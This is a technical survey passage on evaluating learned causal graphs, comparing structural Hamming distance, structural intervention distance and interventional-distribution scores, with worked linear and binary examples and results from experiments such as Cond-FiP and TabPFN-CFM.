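The task is now to predict how Y responds to do(X = x). The true slope is 1, because raising X by one unit through an intervention raises Y by one and does not change C. In data collected without intervention, X has variance 2 and its covariance with Y is 3, so regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1.5. This slope is 0.5 too high because cases with a high X also tend to have a high C. The regression also understates the spread of outcomes. Its residual variance is 1.5, but the variance of Y under the intervention is 2 because C still varies.

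An analyst can compute the effect of X on Y from a graph in two ways. The first is the adjustment formula, which holds the parents of X fixed and then averages over them. The second fits every variable's mechanism and multiplies all of them except X's. In linear systems, the second method is the procedure Zapata Gonzalez describes, which sets a variable and feeds the predictions forward. With the true graph, both methods regress Y on X and C, average over C, and give a slope of 1.

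With a missing edge, they no longer agree.

- If the learned graph omits C → X, then X has no parents, so there is nothing to adjust for and the first method gives 1.5. The parents of Y are still C and X, so the second method gives 1.
- If the learned graph omits C → Y, the parent of X is still C, and adjusting for it gives 1. But the fitted mechanism for Y now uses X alone, so the second method gives 1.5.

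Adjustment relies on correct arrows into the cause, while multiplying mechanisms relies on correct arrows into the variables downstream of it. Comparing the two methods is therefore a way to check a learned graph. With enough data and the true graph, their predictions must agree, so a clear disagreement is a sign that the graph is wrong.

The check fails for a reversed edge. Suppose the learned graph has X → C instead of C → X and is otherwise correct. X again has no parents, so adjustment gives 1.5. Multiplying the mechanisms also gives 1.5, because the model now predicts that raising X by one unit raises C by half a unit, which in turn changes Y. The two methods must agree on this wrong answer because the reversed graph is Markov equivalent to the true one and fits any undisturbed data equally well.

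Reversing X → Y instead makes both methods predict no effect at all.

### What extra edges cost

An extra edge does much less harm, provided that it respects the causal order, meaning that it does not run from a variable to one of its own causes. Suppose the learned graph gives Y extra parents that come before it in the causal order. Their true coefficients are zero once the true parents are in the regression. With unlimited data, the estimated coefficients are also zero, so the prediction is correct. The same argument applies to extra parents of X in the adjustment formula.

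With a finite sample, the estimated coefficients are only close to zero, and this adds variance. For a least-squares regression on k Gaussian predictors with mean zero, fitted without an intercept, the expected squared error on new data of the same kind exceeds the noise variance σ² by

σ²k/(n − k − 1)

The formula follows from the average covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients, which is σ²Σ⁻¹/(n − k − 1), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors. For a new case drawn from the same distribution, the expected excess is the trace of this matrix times Σ, which equals σ²k/(n − k − 1). With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the excess is about 0.03 for three true parents and about 0.14 if the learned graph adds nine more. Both are small compared with the errors in the first table. At n = 20, the excess rises to about 0.19 and 1.7, so a graph with many extra edges can predict as badly as one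 with a missing edge.

Interventions can increase this excess error without introducing bias. If the 12 predictors are independent with variance 1, setting one of the superfluous ones to 10 raises the excess at n = 100 from 0.14 to 1.28, because the model multiplies a small error in that predictor's coefficient by 10. An intervention that breaks a correlation between predictors has a similar effect. With two predictors correlated at 0.9, the excess is 0.02 on ordinary data and 0.11 if an experimenter sets them independently, because the data contain little information about which of the two matters.

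The choice of adjustment set also affects variance. Consider P → X → Y ← Q, again with every coefficient and noise variance equal to 1. Estimating the effect of X on Y requires no adjustment here, and adjusting for either P or Q is also valid. Adjusting for P makes the estimate less precise because it removes half the variation in X, while adjusting for Q makes it more precise because it removes half the noise in Y. At n = 100, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.14 with P and 0.07 with Q, so adjusting for P requires four times as many samples for the same precision. P is the parent of X, and Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, note that the parents of the cause are close to the least efficient valid choice for a large class of estimators.

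A missing edge can improve an estimate if the edge is weak enough. In the system with the common cause, let the coefficient from C to Y be g instead of 1. Leaving C out biases the slope by g/2, but it also makes the estimate less variable, because X varies twice as much when C is not held fixed. The two effects balance when g² = 2/(n − 3), or g ≈ 0.14 at n = 100. Below that value, ignoring C gives a more accurate slope on average than adjusting for it. But a learning method may also drop edges with coefficients well above it. At the 5% level and n = 100, Fisher's test of whether C and Y are independent given X misses the edge about half the time when g is 0.29. At that value of g, leaving C out makes the mean squared error of the slope about 2.6 times as large as it is with C included.

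### Counting wrong effects: the structural intervention distance

SHD gives every mistake in these examples a score of 1. The structural intervention distance (SID) counts the wrong effects instead. Let G be the true graph and H the learned one. Peters and Bühlmann call the effect of i on j falsely inferred if adjusting for the parents of i in H gives the wrong interventional distribution for at least one joint distribution that G allows. SID(G, H) is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) with a falsely inferred effect. They prove that it depends on the graphs alone. A pair counts if one of these conditions holds:

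- j is a parent of i in H, so the formula predicts no effect, but j is a descendant of i in G, meaning that a directed path runs from i to j.
- j is not a parent of i in H, and the parents of i in H are not a valid adjustment set for the effect of i on j in G.

A valid adjustment set must not contain any variable that comes after i on a directed path from i to j, or any descendant of such a variable. It must also block every other path between i and j. A set blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

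The system with the common cause has six ordered pairs of variables. If the learned graph H is missing C → X, X has no parents in H, and the path through C stays open. The formula then gets the effect of X on Y wrong and also wrongly predicts that X affects C, with a slope of 0.5, so SID is 2. If C → Y is missing, only the effect of Y on C is wrong. The formula adjusts for X and gives a slope of 1/3, although Y has no effect on C, so SID is 1. If H reverses C → X, the formula gets every effect of C and X wrong, and SID is 4.

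Deleting an edge changes the parents of one variable, and reversing an edge changes the parents of two. In a graph with p variables, each variable is the cause in p − 1 pairs, so one missing edge can make at most p − 1 predicted effects wrong, and one reversed edge at most 2(p − 1). Both limits can be reached. In Peters and Bühlmann's example with five variables, reversing one edge makes eight of the 20 predicted effects wrong. *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Scutari, Sato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six variables in which one missing edge makes five predicted effects wrong, because it leaves a variable with no parents to adjust for.

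SID is 0 exactly when the learned graph H contains every true edge, however many extra edges it has. If the true graph has no edges and H links every pair, SHD takes its largest possible value, p(p − 1)/2, but SID is still 0. This matches the finding that extra edges only increase variance, which SID does not measure. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of edges. SID and this difference are both zero only if H is exactly right.

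### How far SHD and SID disagree

Peters and Bühlmann drew 10,000 pairs of random graphs with five variables and 10,000 pairs with 20, and computed the SHD and SID for each pair. Pairs with an SHD of only 1 or 2 had widely different SIDs. They also gave the true graph in each pair a linear Gaussian system with random coefficients, and counted how many effects were wrong when they adjusted for the parents in the other graph. The count matched the SID in all 20,000 cases. It could have been lower, because SID counts an effect as wrong if it is wrong for at least one distribution, and they tested only one per pair. They treated any difference above 10⁻⁸ as an error, so the match doesn't show how large the errors were.

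The choice of distance can reverse the ranking of learning methods. The table gives each method's average distances over 100 sparse linear systems, each with 40 variables (1,560 ordered pairs of variables), about 30 true edges and 100 samples. Most of the methods return an equivalence class of graphs, so the table gives the lowest and highest SID in the class.

| Method | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
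| PC | 22.6 | 91.3 to 124.2 |
| Conservative PC | 27.2 | 56.7 to 147.5 |
| GES | 45.4 | 58.9 to 65.9 |
| Greedy search assuming equal noise variances | 43.7 | 37.2 |
| Random graph, ignoring the data | 377.9 | 119.1 |

PC has the best SHD of the five, but its SID is not clearly better than that of a random graph. GES and the equal-variance search make about twice as many edge errors as PC, and an empty graph, with an SHD of about 30, would beat them both. Yet both searches get more effects right than PC, probably because PC tends to miss or reverse edges, while the searches add more extra edges, which SID does not count. The equal-variance search also had an advantage because the simulated data satisfied its assumption.

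With five variables and 100 samples, the random graph had a lower SID than the worst graph in PC's class in 77 of 100 runs. It had a lower SHD than PC's estimate in only eight. Peters and Bühlmann conclude that relying on SHD leads one to underestimate the number of samples needed for reliable causal conclusions.

Because SID ignores extra edges, a method can score well by returning a dense graph, but only if the causal order is right. Adding edges in a random order gains little. Against the same kind of 40-variable systems, random graphs that linked every pair averaged an SID of 110, compared with 134 for sparse random graphs.

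The range of SID values for an equivalence class can be very wide. If the true graph is a chain, its class contains both the chain itself, with an SID of 0, and the fully reversed chain, for which every effect is wrong. An analyst who picks one graph from the class could end up with either. (Averaging the predictions over the class is an alternative.)

### Distances for other ways of using a graph

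SID assumes that the analyst adjusts for the parents of the cause. Another method can get different effects wrong from the same graph, as the missing edges above show. Henckel and colleagues therefore define a family of distances, one for each rule for turning a graph into a formula. The rule produces a formula for each pair of variables from the learned graph, a second procedure checks whether that formula is correct in the true graph, and the distance is the number of incorrect formulas. This distance is SID when the rule is parent adjustment.

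Two other rules first check whether the outcome is a descendant of the cause in the learned graph, and predict no effect if it isn't. If it is, one rule adjusts for all ancestors of the cause, meaning every variable with a directed path to it. The other uses the optimal adjustment set, which gives the most precise estimates for a large class of estimators. This set consists of the parents of the outcome and of any mediators (variables on a directed path from the cause to the outcome), excluding the cause, the mediators and anything the mediators affect.

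Applying each rule to the system with the common cause gives the following wrong effects. The last row is the result of multiplying the fitted mechanisms, which is not one of their distances.

| Rule | C → X missing | C → Y missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of the cause (SID) | X on Y, X on C | Y on C |
| Ancestors of the cause | X on Y, C on X | None |
| Optimal adjustment set | C on X, C on Y | X on Y |
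| Multiplying mechanisms | C on X, C on Y | X on Y, C on Y |

When C → X is missing, every rule gets two effects wrong, but not the same two. The last two rules get the effect of X on Y right, and the first two get it wrong. When C → Y is missing, the reverse is true. A distance is therefore a good guide only if it matches how the analyst will use the graph, and the analyst may need only a small share of the cause-outcome pairs. Henckel and colleagues let the user restrict the count to particular causes and outcomes.

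The ancestor distance is zero exactly when every causal order that fits the learned graph also fits the true one. The chain C → X → Y meets this condition even though it lacks the edge C → Y. SID can still be high for such graphs. If the true graph links every pair of p variables in order and the learned graph keeps only the links between neighbours, SID is p² − 4p + 4. That is 1 for three variables but 64 out of 90 for ten, and the share approaches 100% as the graph grows. A method that learns the order well but misses many edges may have a poor SID and a perfect ancestor distance, but the analyst has to adjust for all ancestors to benefit.

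It is less clear how often the choice of adjustment rule matters in practice. In Peters and Bühlmann's test on dense random graphs with five variables, adjusting for the smallest valid set instead of the parents left SID unchanged in about 70% of cases and changed it only slightly in the rest. They compared only these two rules, not the ancestor rule.

For equivalence classes, Henckel and colleagues replace the range of SIDs with a single number. If the learned class leaves an effect undetermined, the rule returns "not identifiable", which counts as correct if the true class also leaves that effect undetermined. This suits an analyst who would rather collect more data than guess a direction. However, two classes that each consist of one undirected path through all the variables have a distance of zero even if they share no edge, because neither determines any effect. Extra edges are also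 no longer harmless. Linking every pair of variables makes every direction undetermined, so the distance from a true graph without edges is as large as possible.

Their software is also much faster than the original SID code, which took almost two hours to compare two sparse graphs with 1,000 variables. Researchers have begun to report the newer distances alongside SHD. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026), for example, gives SHD in its main text and the ancestor distance in an appendix, and notes that the choice of metric affects how algorithms compare.

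All of these distances assume that there are no hidden common causes. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (Li and Kilbertus, 2025) extends the approach to graphs in which a double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause of two variables. Adjustment is not enough for these graphs, because some effects can be computed from the data only with more complicated formulas. An effect may also have several correct formulas. The paper's fixing identification distance lists the formulas that each graph gives for each effect, simplifies them algebraically, and compares the lists. Each cause-effect pair adds between 0 and 1, depending on the share of the learned graph's formulas that the true graph does not give. If the effect is computable in only one of the graphs, the pair adds 1.

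To see which mistakes matter most, Li and Kilbertus made single changes to random graphs with five observed variables. Reversing an edge could change the distance greatly. Adding or deleting a double-headed arrow changed it least on average, but a few of those changes had large effects, so missing a hidden cause is usually a minor error but occasionally a serious one. When they made several changes at once, the distance had a correlation of 0.82 with SHD, but graphs with the same SHD still differed considerably in distance. The method compares formulas algebraically, so it may count two formulas as different even when they always give the same answer in the true graph. Its computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, which for now limits it to small graphs.

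### Scoring the predicted distribution

None of the graph distances depends on effect size. Suppose the coefficient from C to Y in the second system is 0.02 instead of 1. If the learned graph omits C → X, adjustment gives a slope of 1.01 for the effect of X on Y instead of the true 1. This error is negligible for almost any purpose, but SHD is 1 and SID is 2, the same as when the slope was 1.5.

Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, propose comparing the predicted distribution with the true one. They use the total variation distance, which for a discrete outcome is

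TV = ½ Σ |P(y | do(x)) − P̂(y | do(x))|

where P̂ is the model's prediction and the sum is over the values of the outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In their example, V₃ is V₁ + 0.1V₂ plus noise. Omitting either arrow gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 1. But under an intervention that sets the omitted cause to 2, the total variation distance is 0.68 if the missing cause is V₁ and 0.08 if it is V₂. (The one effect that SID counts as wrong here is that of V₃ on the omitted cause. The effect that Garant and Jensen measure runs the other way, and is wrong only for someone who uses the fitted mechanism of V₃.)

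They also compared extra and missing edges in three real computer systems, where they could run every combination of settings on every test case. The systems were the Java Development Kit, the PostgreSQL database and web requests over HTTP. From each full experiment, they drew a sample in which the settings depended on a feature of the test case, to imitate observational data. They then made two altered versions of a graph that allows correct estimates, one in which a setting had arrows into every outcome and one in which it had arrows into none. The table gives medians over the settings, with the total variation distance summed over all pairs of settings and outcomes.

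| System | Test cases | Extra edges: SHD | SID | TV | Missing edges: SHD | SID | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 473 | 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 2 | 5 | 0.41 |
| PostgreSQL | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 4 | 6 | 0.35 |
| HTTP | 2,599 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |

Missing edges changed the predictions more than extra edges did in all three systems, but for Java, SHD ranks the two kinds of error in the opposite order. The extra edges had their largest effect in the smallest dataset, as expected if they only add variance, and SID does not capture this effect. A weakness of the test is that it compared the predictions with those of the unaltered graph fitted to data, not with the outcome of the full experiment. The figures therefore measure how far the alterations moved the predictions, not how far the predictions were from the truth.

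The measures disagree even more clearly when the strength of the dependences varies. Garant and Jensen ran PC, GES and a hybrid method on simulated systems with dependences ten times weaker or stronger than usual. In the weaker systems, the methods scored worse on SHD and SID, because weak edges are hard to find, but better on total variation distance, because missing a weak edge hardly changes a prediction. The measures also ranked the methods differently. On 30 random graphs with 14 variables and 5,000 samples, GES predicted interventional distributions best, but neither SHD nor SID ranked it first.

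After surveying how researchers evaluate causal learning methods, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) argue in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* that most evaluations rely too heavily on structural measures and synthetic data. They recommend scoring the predicted interventional distributions directly, using data from real systems where experiments can establish the true distributions. In their own comparisons, SHD was only weakly related to total variation.

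Peyrard and West (2020), in *A Ladder of Causal Distances*, give the general form of such a score. The intervention distance between two causal models M₁ and M₂ is

ID(M₁, M₂) = E_I E_i [ D( P₁(· | do(I = i)), P₂(· | do(I = i)) ) ]

The outer average is over the intervened variable I, and the inner average is over the value i it is set to. D is any distance between two distributions over all the variables. The experiments use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The average in the experiments also includes the case of no intervention.

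They use two variables to show how much a graph distance can miss. In one model, B is A plus noise, and in the other, B is −A plus noise. Both have the graph A → B, so SHD and SID are 0. But if A is the dose of a drug and B is the gain in life expectancy, the two models imply opposite policies. Under do(A = 3) with noise variance 1, the Wasserstein distance between their predictions for B is 6. Strictly speaking, SID does not apply here, because it assumes that both models agree on the observational data. But if A varies little in those data, both models fit almost equally well, and a small sample could easily give the wrong sign.

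On 90 random pairs of models, Peyrard and West found little correlation between SID and the intervention distance. They also ran eight learning methods on simulated and real networks and fitted the parameters the same way each time, so only the graphs differed. SHD, SID and the intervention distance still ranked the methods differently.

The intervention distance also has drawbacks. It depends on which interventions the user includes, how large they are, and what units the variables are in, unless the user rescales the variables. A model may do well on average and still be badly wrong about the effect someone needs. Computing the distance requires either the true model or data from the interventions.

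Henckel and colleagues argue for purely graphical distances because they do not depend on the sample size, tuning or choice of estimator, and can compare a learned graph with one drawn by an expert without specifying any distributions. They also consider SHD reasonable for someone who only wants to know which variables directly cause which. These are good reasons to report a graphical distance, but it does not measure prediction error.

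Other researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues, 2023) uses data to estimate how far apart the interventional distributions are for each pair of variables, so a small error counts for less than a large one. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) compares both the distributions and the graphs, using data from several environments when the true graph is unknown.

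For most real systems, nobody knows the true graph, so a model can only be scored on interventional data. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) describes a common score, the interventional negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p over data from interventions the model has not seen. *PACER* (2026) reports SHD and SID on a protein-signalling dataset for which experts have drawn a graph, and the interventional log-likelihood and mean absolute error on a gene-perturbation dataset that has no such graph.

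The likelihood score is closer to value prediction than to effect prediction. A model built on a causal graph computes the likelihood one variable at a time, given the observed values of that variable's parents. It does not have to carry an intervention's effect through several mechanisms, so errors that would build up along a path may not show in the score.

Graph distances have the opposite limitation, because they measure only effect prediction. In the chain X → Y → Z, reversing either edge gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 3, and omitting X → Y gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 1. The graph that omits X → Y therefore has the lowest SID of the three, but predicting Y from its learned parents under do(X = 3) gives an error of 10 with this graph and 0.5 with the graph that reverses Y → Z. Under do(Z = 3), the errors are 2 and 3.5, so the graph that omits X → Y has the smaller error.

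A score based on predictions also combines error from a wrong graph with error from a small sample, and neither total variation nor the intervention distance separates the two. Controlled experiments with trained models can separate them because the experimenter knows the true graph.

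## Learned graphs against the true graph in controlled experiments

Controlled experiments can separately measure the two gaps defined earlier, the prediction error due to a wrong graph and the error due to poorly fitted mechanisms. Ke and colleagues ran a small precursor to such experiments in their 2019 paper on SDI. They intervened on one variable in each of four three-variable graphs and scored predictions of the other two. The model with learned parents beat an all-variables model on every graph. On the chain, its average log-likelihood was −0.38, against −0.46 for the all-variables model (higher is better). But SDI recovers graphs this small without error, so the test compared the right parents with no graph at all and could not show how much a wrong graph harms predictions.

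### Six models that differ in their inputs

Scherrer and colleagues published an early systematic test in 2022. They drew random graphs with 10 or 20 variables at three densities, ER-1 to ER-3, and used neural networks with random weights as the mechanisms that generated discrete data. Each intervention set one variable to a value drawn uniformly at random. The training sets ranged from 100 to 2,000 samples, half observational and half interventional.

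Every model had one small neural network per variable, and all the networks were the same size, so no model could represent more complicated relationships than another. The models differed only in their inputs and in how they used the data.

| Model | Inputs for predicting a variable | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | Its true parents | Observational half |
| Learned graph | Its learned parents | Observational half for the networks, interventional half for the graph |
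| Children | Its true children | Observational half |
| Neighbours | Its true parents and children | Observational half |
| All variables | Every other variable | Observational half |
| All variables, trained to adapt | Every other variable | Interventional half |

The learned-graph model used the alternating mask-learning procedure described earlier. The last model in the table used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few more training steps can adapt to a new intervention.

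The models had to predict the values of variables under unseen interventions. Each model's score was the average of −ln p over all variables, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct value, so lower is better. Scherrer and colleagues present most of their results as curves, which show the direction of a difference more clearly than its exact size.

### How the learned graph catches up

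With few samples, the true-graph model predicted better than the learned-graph model. As the sample grew, the SHD between the learned and true graphs fell and the learned-graph model's predictions improved. With enough data, both models reached the bound that Scherrer and colleagues computed from the true mechanisms. The learned-graph model matched the true-graph model by 1,000 samples on the sparsest graphs but needed more on denser graphs.

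A rough calculation shows how SHD relates to this score. Suppose every variable is binary and copies its only parent 90% of the time. Predicting a variable from its parent then scores 0.33, and predicting it with no inputs scores 0.69, the same as predicting a fair coin flip. In a system of 20 variables, each missing edge therefore raises the average score by about 0.018. One or two missing edges would hardly show in a plot, but ten would add 0.18.

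Scherrer and colleagues attribute the slower convergence on dense graphs to the difficulty of finding the structure. That difficulty probably explains most of the slowdown. But a variable in a dense graph also has more parents, so its network has a more complicated mechanism to learn even when every parent is correctly identified.

The design probably understates the value of knowing the true graph, because the true-graph model ignored the interventional half of the data while the learned-graph model used all of it. With 100 training samples, the true-graph model fitted its networks to only 50. An intervention on one variable leaves the other mechanisms intact, so if the other 50 samples were spread evenly over interventions on 20 variables, about 47 of them would also have been valid data for any given mechanism. However, the learned-graph model's networks had to train while their parent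 sets were still changing, and some of its disadvantage may come from that rather than from wrong edges in the final graph.

Both models also did better than the all-variables models when data were scarce. Their lead was larger on sparse graphs than on dense ones, and larger with 20 variables than with 10. If ER-1 means one edge per variable, as it usually does, a variable in a 20-variable graph has one parent on average, so the true graph rules out 18 of the 19 possible inputs, compared with 16 at ER-3. An all-variables network has to learn from the data that most of its inputs are useless, and 50 samples are too few to learn this. By about 1,000 samples, the all-variables models matched the other two on the average score.

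Density thus had two effects in this experiment. It made the graph harder to learn, and it reduced the advantage of having it.

### Why the neighbours model had the best average

In the main comparison on 20 variables, the neighbours model had the lowest average score at every density and sample size, below both causal models. But it sometimes failed badly at predicting the parents of the variable the experimenter had intervened on.

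The earlier section on edge errors covered the algebra for squared error. The binary example below shows how much more heavily the log score penalizes confident mistakes. Let X be a fair coin flip, let Y copy X 90% of the time, and let Z copy Y 90% of the time. The table gives the average score for predicting Y.

| Inputs | Z left alone | Z set at random |
|---|---|---|
| X (true parent) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
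| Z (child) | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| X and Z (neighbours) | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When X and Z agree, the neighbours model predicts Y with 99% confidence. This is justified as long as Z still copies Y. When Z is random, X and Z agree half the time by chance, and the model is still 99% confident in those cases but wrong in 10% of them. The model that uses only the child then does worse than one with no inputs.

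If the experimenter intervenes on one of 20 variables chosen at random, the target is Z in only one test in 20. Averaged over all the tests, the error in predicting Y is 0.20 for the neighbours model and 0.33 for the parents-only model. The parents-only model would have the lower average error only if more than 37% of the interventions were on Z.

Scherrer and colleagues found this pattern by breaking the average score down into separate scores for four groups of variables. They chose a setting in which all the models had similar averages, with 20 variables, ER-1 graphs and 1,000 training samples.

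- On the intervened variable itself, the non-causal models did better. The intervention cuts the variable's link to its parents, so a parents-only model has nothing to predict it from, but its children still carry information about it.
- On variables without parents, the non-causal models again did better, for the same reason.
- On the parents of the intervened variable (leaving out those with no parents of their own), the true-graph and learned-graph models kept their accuracy. The other models did much worse, and their scores varied widely.
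- On everything except the intervened variable and the variables without parents, all the models were about equally good apart from the children model, which was clearly worse.

The failures on parents barely affect the average score because they are rare. At one edge per variable, the intervened variable has one parent on average, so at most about one prediction in 20 can fail this way. If a model scores one unit worse on those predictions, its average worsens by only 0.05. The failures were worst on sparse graphs, where a variable has few other predictors to outweigh a misleading child.

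An analyst who often needs to predict the causes of a variable that someone has just changed should therefore ignore the average score. One who wants to fill in missing values across a whole dataset might prefer the neighbours model. Anyone who knows both the graph and the target of the intervention can do better than either by using the children as inputs except when one of them is the target. In the binary example, this gives 0.33 when Z is the target and 0.18 otherwise.

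### Retraining after the intervention

Scherrer and colleagues also trained the models further on a small number of samples from the new distribution, after initial training on 1,000 ordinary samples. The models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than the all-variables models, which overfitted with only about one to ten new samples. Among the models with restricted inputs, the true-graph and learned-graph models adapted slightly faster than the rest.

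In the binary chain, setting Z at random changes only Z's mechanism, so a parents-only model has one network to correct. An all-variables model must also correct its network for Y, because the best way to predict Y from X and Z has changed too. In the experiments, the updates to the causal models fell mostly on the intervened variable's network, although the training procedure did not require this. With very few new samples, updating only that network helped. Updating every network in proportion to how badly it predicted the new data also worked, and this does not require knowing which variable was intervened on.

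By 1,000 samples, however, the learned-graph model had largely found the true graph. The results therefore show that causal models adapt well when their graph is nearly correct, but not how they would adapt with a poor one. Scherrer and colleagues also note that they tested only one family of graph-learning methods, on systems where every relevant variable was observed.

### Wrong graphs and poorly fitted mechanisms

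A later experiment tests effect prediction on systems of up to 100 variables. Mahajan, Gladrow and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations*, introduce Cond-FiP, a pretrained network that takes a dataset and a graph and returns the mechanisms. They trained it on about four million simulated systems, each with 20 variables and 400 samples. Its predecessor, FiP, has a similar design but trains from scratch on each new dataset, which takes about half an hour. Both networks treat the graph as fixed, and each variable's mechanism can use only that variable's parents in the graph.

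Both predict the effect of an intervention by passing it forward through the fitted mechanisms. In the tests, Mahajan and colleagues supplied the true noise values for each case, so a perfect model would have had zero error. Any error therefore comes from the graph or the mechanisms.

They tested each method with the true graph and with a graph that AVICI had inferred from the same 400 observational samples. In a separate test, they kept the true graph and cut the sample to 50. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over six or nine systems per row. "Familiar" systems resemble those in Cond-FiP's training, and "unfamiliar" ones have different kinds of graphs, noise and parameters. (FiP has no prior training, so the distinction matters only for Cond-FiP.)

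| Mechanisms | Variables | FiP: true graph, n = 400 | FiP: true graph, n = 50 | FiP: inferred graph, n = 400 | Cond-FiP: true graph, n = 400 | Cond-FiP: true graph, n = 50 | Cond-FiP: inferred graph, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, familiar | 20 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Linear, unfamiliar | 20 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Nonlinear, familiar | 20 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
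| Nonlinear, unfamiliar | 20 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Linear, familiar | 100 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Linear, unfamiliar | 100 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Nonlinear, familiar | 100 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Nonlinear, unfamiliar | 100 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

In linear systems, most of the error comes from the inferred graph. In the first row, FiP's error is 0.09 with the true graph, and the inferred graph adds 0.21, for a total of 0.30. With 100 variables, the inferred graph accounts for 0.57 of the 0.65 total. The rest is small because linear mechanisms are easy to fit once the parents are known.

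In the unfamiliar nonlinear systems, by contrast, mistakes in the graph account for the smaller part of the error. With 20 variables, FiP's error is 0.25 with the true graph, and using the inferred graph adds 0.06. Cutting the sample from 400 to 50 adds 0.24. An analyst with a small sample from such a system would gain more from additional data for the mechanisms than from a perfect graph. The standard errors reach 0.08 in some rows, so small differences such as Cond-FiP's 0.31 against 0.33 mean little. But for both methods, the inferred graph gave a larger error than the true one at every size and for every type of system tested.

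Pretraining greatly reduced the error caused by a small sample. Cond-FiP's error rose by at most 0.05 in any row when the sample fell to 50, because it had already learned from the simulated systems what mechanisms usually look like. But pretraining did not reduce the error caused by a wrong graph. With the inferred graphs, the errors of Cond-FiP and FiP were within 0.02 of each other in every row, and two other methods for fitting mechanisms did no better. On familiar linear systems with 100 variables, the four methods had errors between 0.05 and 0.14 with the true graph and between 0.64 and 0.68 with the inferred one.

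Mahajan and colleagues conclude that Cond-FiP can generalise to new systems without the true graph, since it stays competitive with the other methods. But it stays competitive only because all the methods, including Cond-FiP, get worse without the true graph.

More data would not remove all of Cond-FiP's remaining error either. In a test with 1,000 samples per dataset, its error on familiar nonlinear systems with 20 variables was 0.27, no better than with 400 samples. FiP's error in the same test was 0.16. So when a pretrained model is given the true graph, its remaining error may come more from the limits of its training than from the sample size.

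The experiment did not combine an inferred graph with a sample of 50, where the inferred graph and the small sample would both worsen predictions and the graph itself would be less accurate. The results also omit the accuracy of AVICI's graphs, so readers cannot calculate how much prediction error increases per wrong edge.

A third test gives some idea of that effect. Mahajan and colleagues deleted a random share of the true edges from the graphs of unfamiliar nonlinear systems with 100 variables. The task was to reproduce data from the noise, without any intervention.

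| Share of edges deleted | 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiP | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cond-FiP | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

On the same task, AVICI's graphs gave errors of 0.64 and 0.63, about the same as deleting between 5% and 10% of the edges at random. AVICI very likely made more mistakes than that, but learning methods mostly miss weak edges, which matter little, while random deletion removes edges regardless of strength. Tests with randomly damaged graphs may therefore exaggerate the harm that a given number of missing edges causes in practice. These tests also leave out reversed edges, which cause harm mainly under interventions.

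### A pretrained model with an optional graph

*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) presents TabPFN-CFM, a model that, unlike Cond-FiP, can run without a graph. It takes a table of observational data with a two-valued treatment, an outcome and up to 33 other variables, and predicts the outcome for a new case. Zhu and colleagues trained it on simulated systems, many with hidden variables, and withheld the graph in half of the training examples so that the same network can predict with or without it. Comparing the network's predictions in these two conditions isolates the value of knowing the graph.

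The model predicts outcomes for three kinds of query. An observational query is about the outcome under the treatment the case received. An interventional query is about the outcome if someone switched the treatment. A counterfactual query is the same as an interventional one, but also supplies the outcome that occurred under the original treatment. The table gives mean squared errors over 500 simulated datasets, first without the graph and then with the true graph. The unfamiliar systems use a type of function that was absent from training.

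| Systems and query | n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, observational | 0.616 / 0.616 | 0.460 / 0.460 | 0.433 / 0.433 |
| Familiar, interventional | 0.804 / 0.769 | 0.619 / 0.583 | 0.578 / 0.551 |
| Familiar, counterfactual | 0.400 / 0.355 | 0.276 / 0.239 | 0.247 / 0.215 |
| Unfamiliar, observational | 0.803 / 0.803 | 0.600 / 0.600 | 0.537 / 0.538 |
| Unfamiliar, interventional | 1.010 / 0.991 | 0.802 / 0.778 | 0.765 / 0.739 |
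| Unfamiliar, counterfactual | 0.809 / 0.766 | 0.654 / 0.616 | 0.607 / 0.572 |

The true graph improved every interventional and counterfactual result, but not by much. On unfamiliar systems with 1,024 samples, it lowered the interventional error by 3% and the counterfactual error by 6%. Increasing the sample from 32 to 1,024 without any graph lowered the interventional error by 24%. On familiar systems, knowing the graph helped almost as much as quadrupling the sample from 256 to 1,024 for interventional queries, and slightly more than quadrupling it for counterfactual ones.

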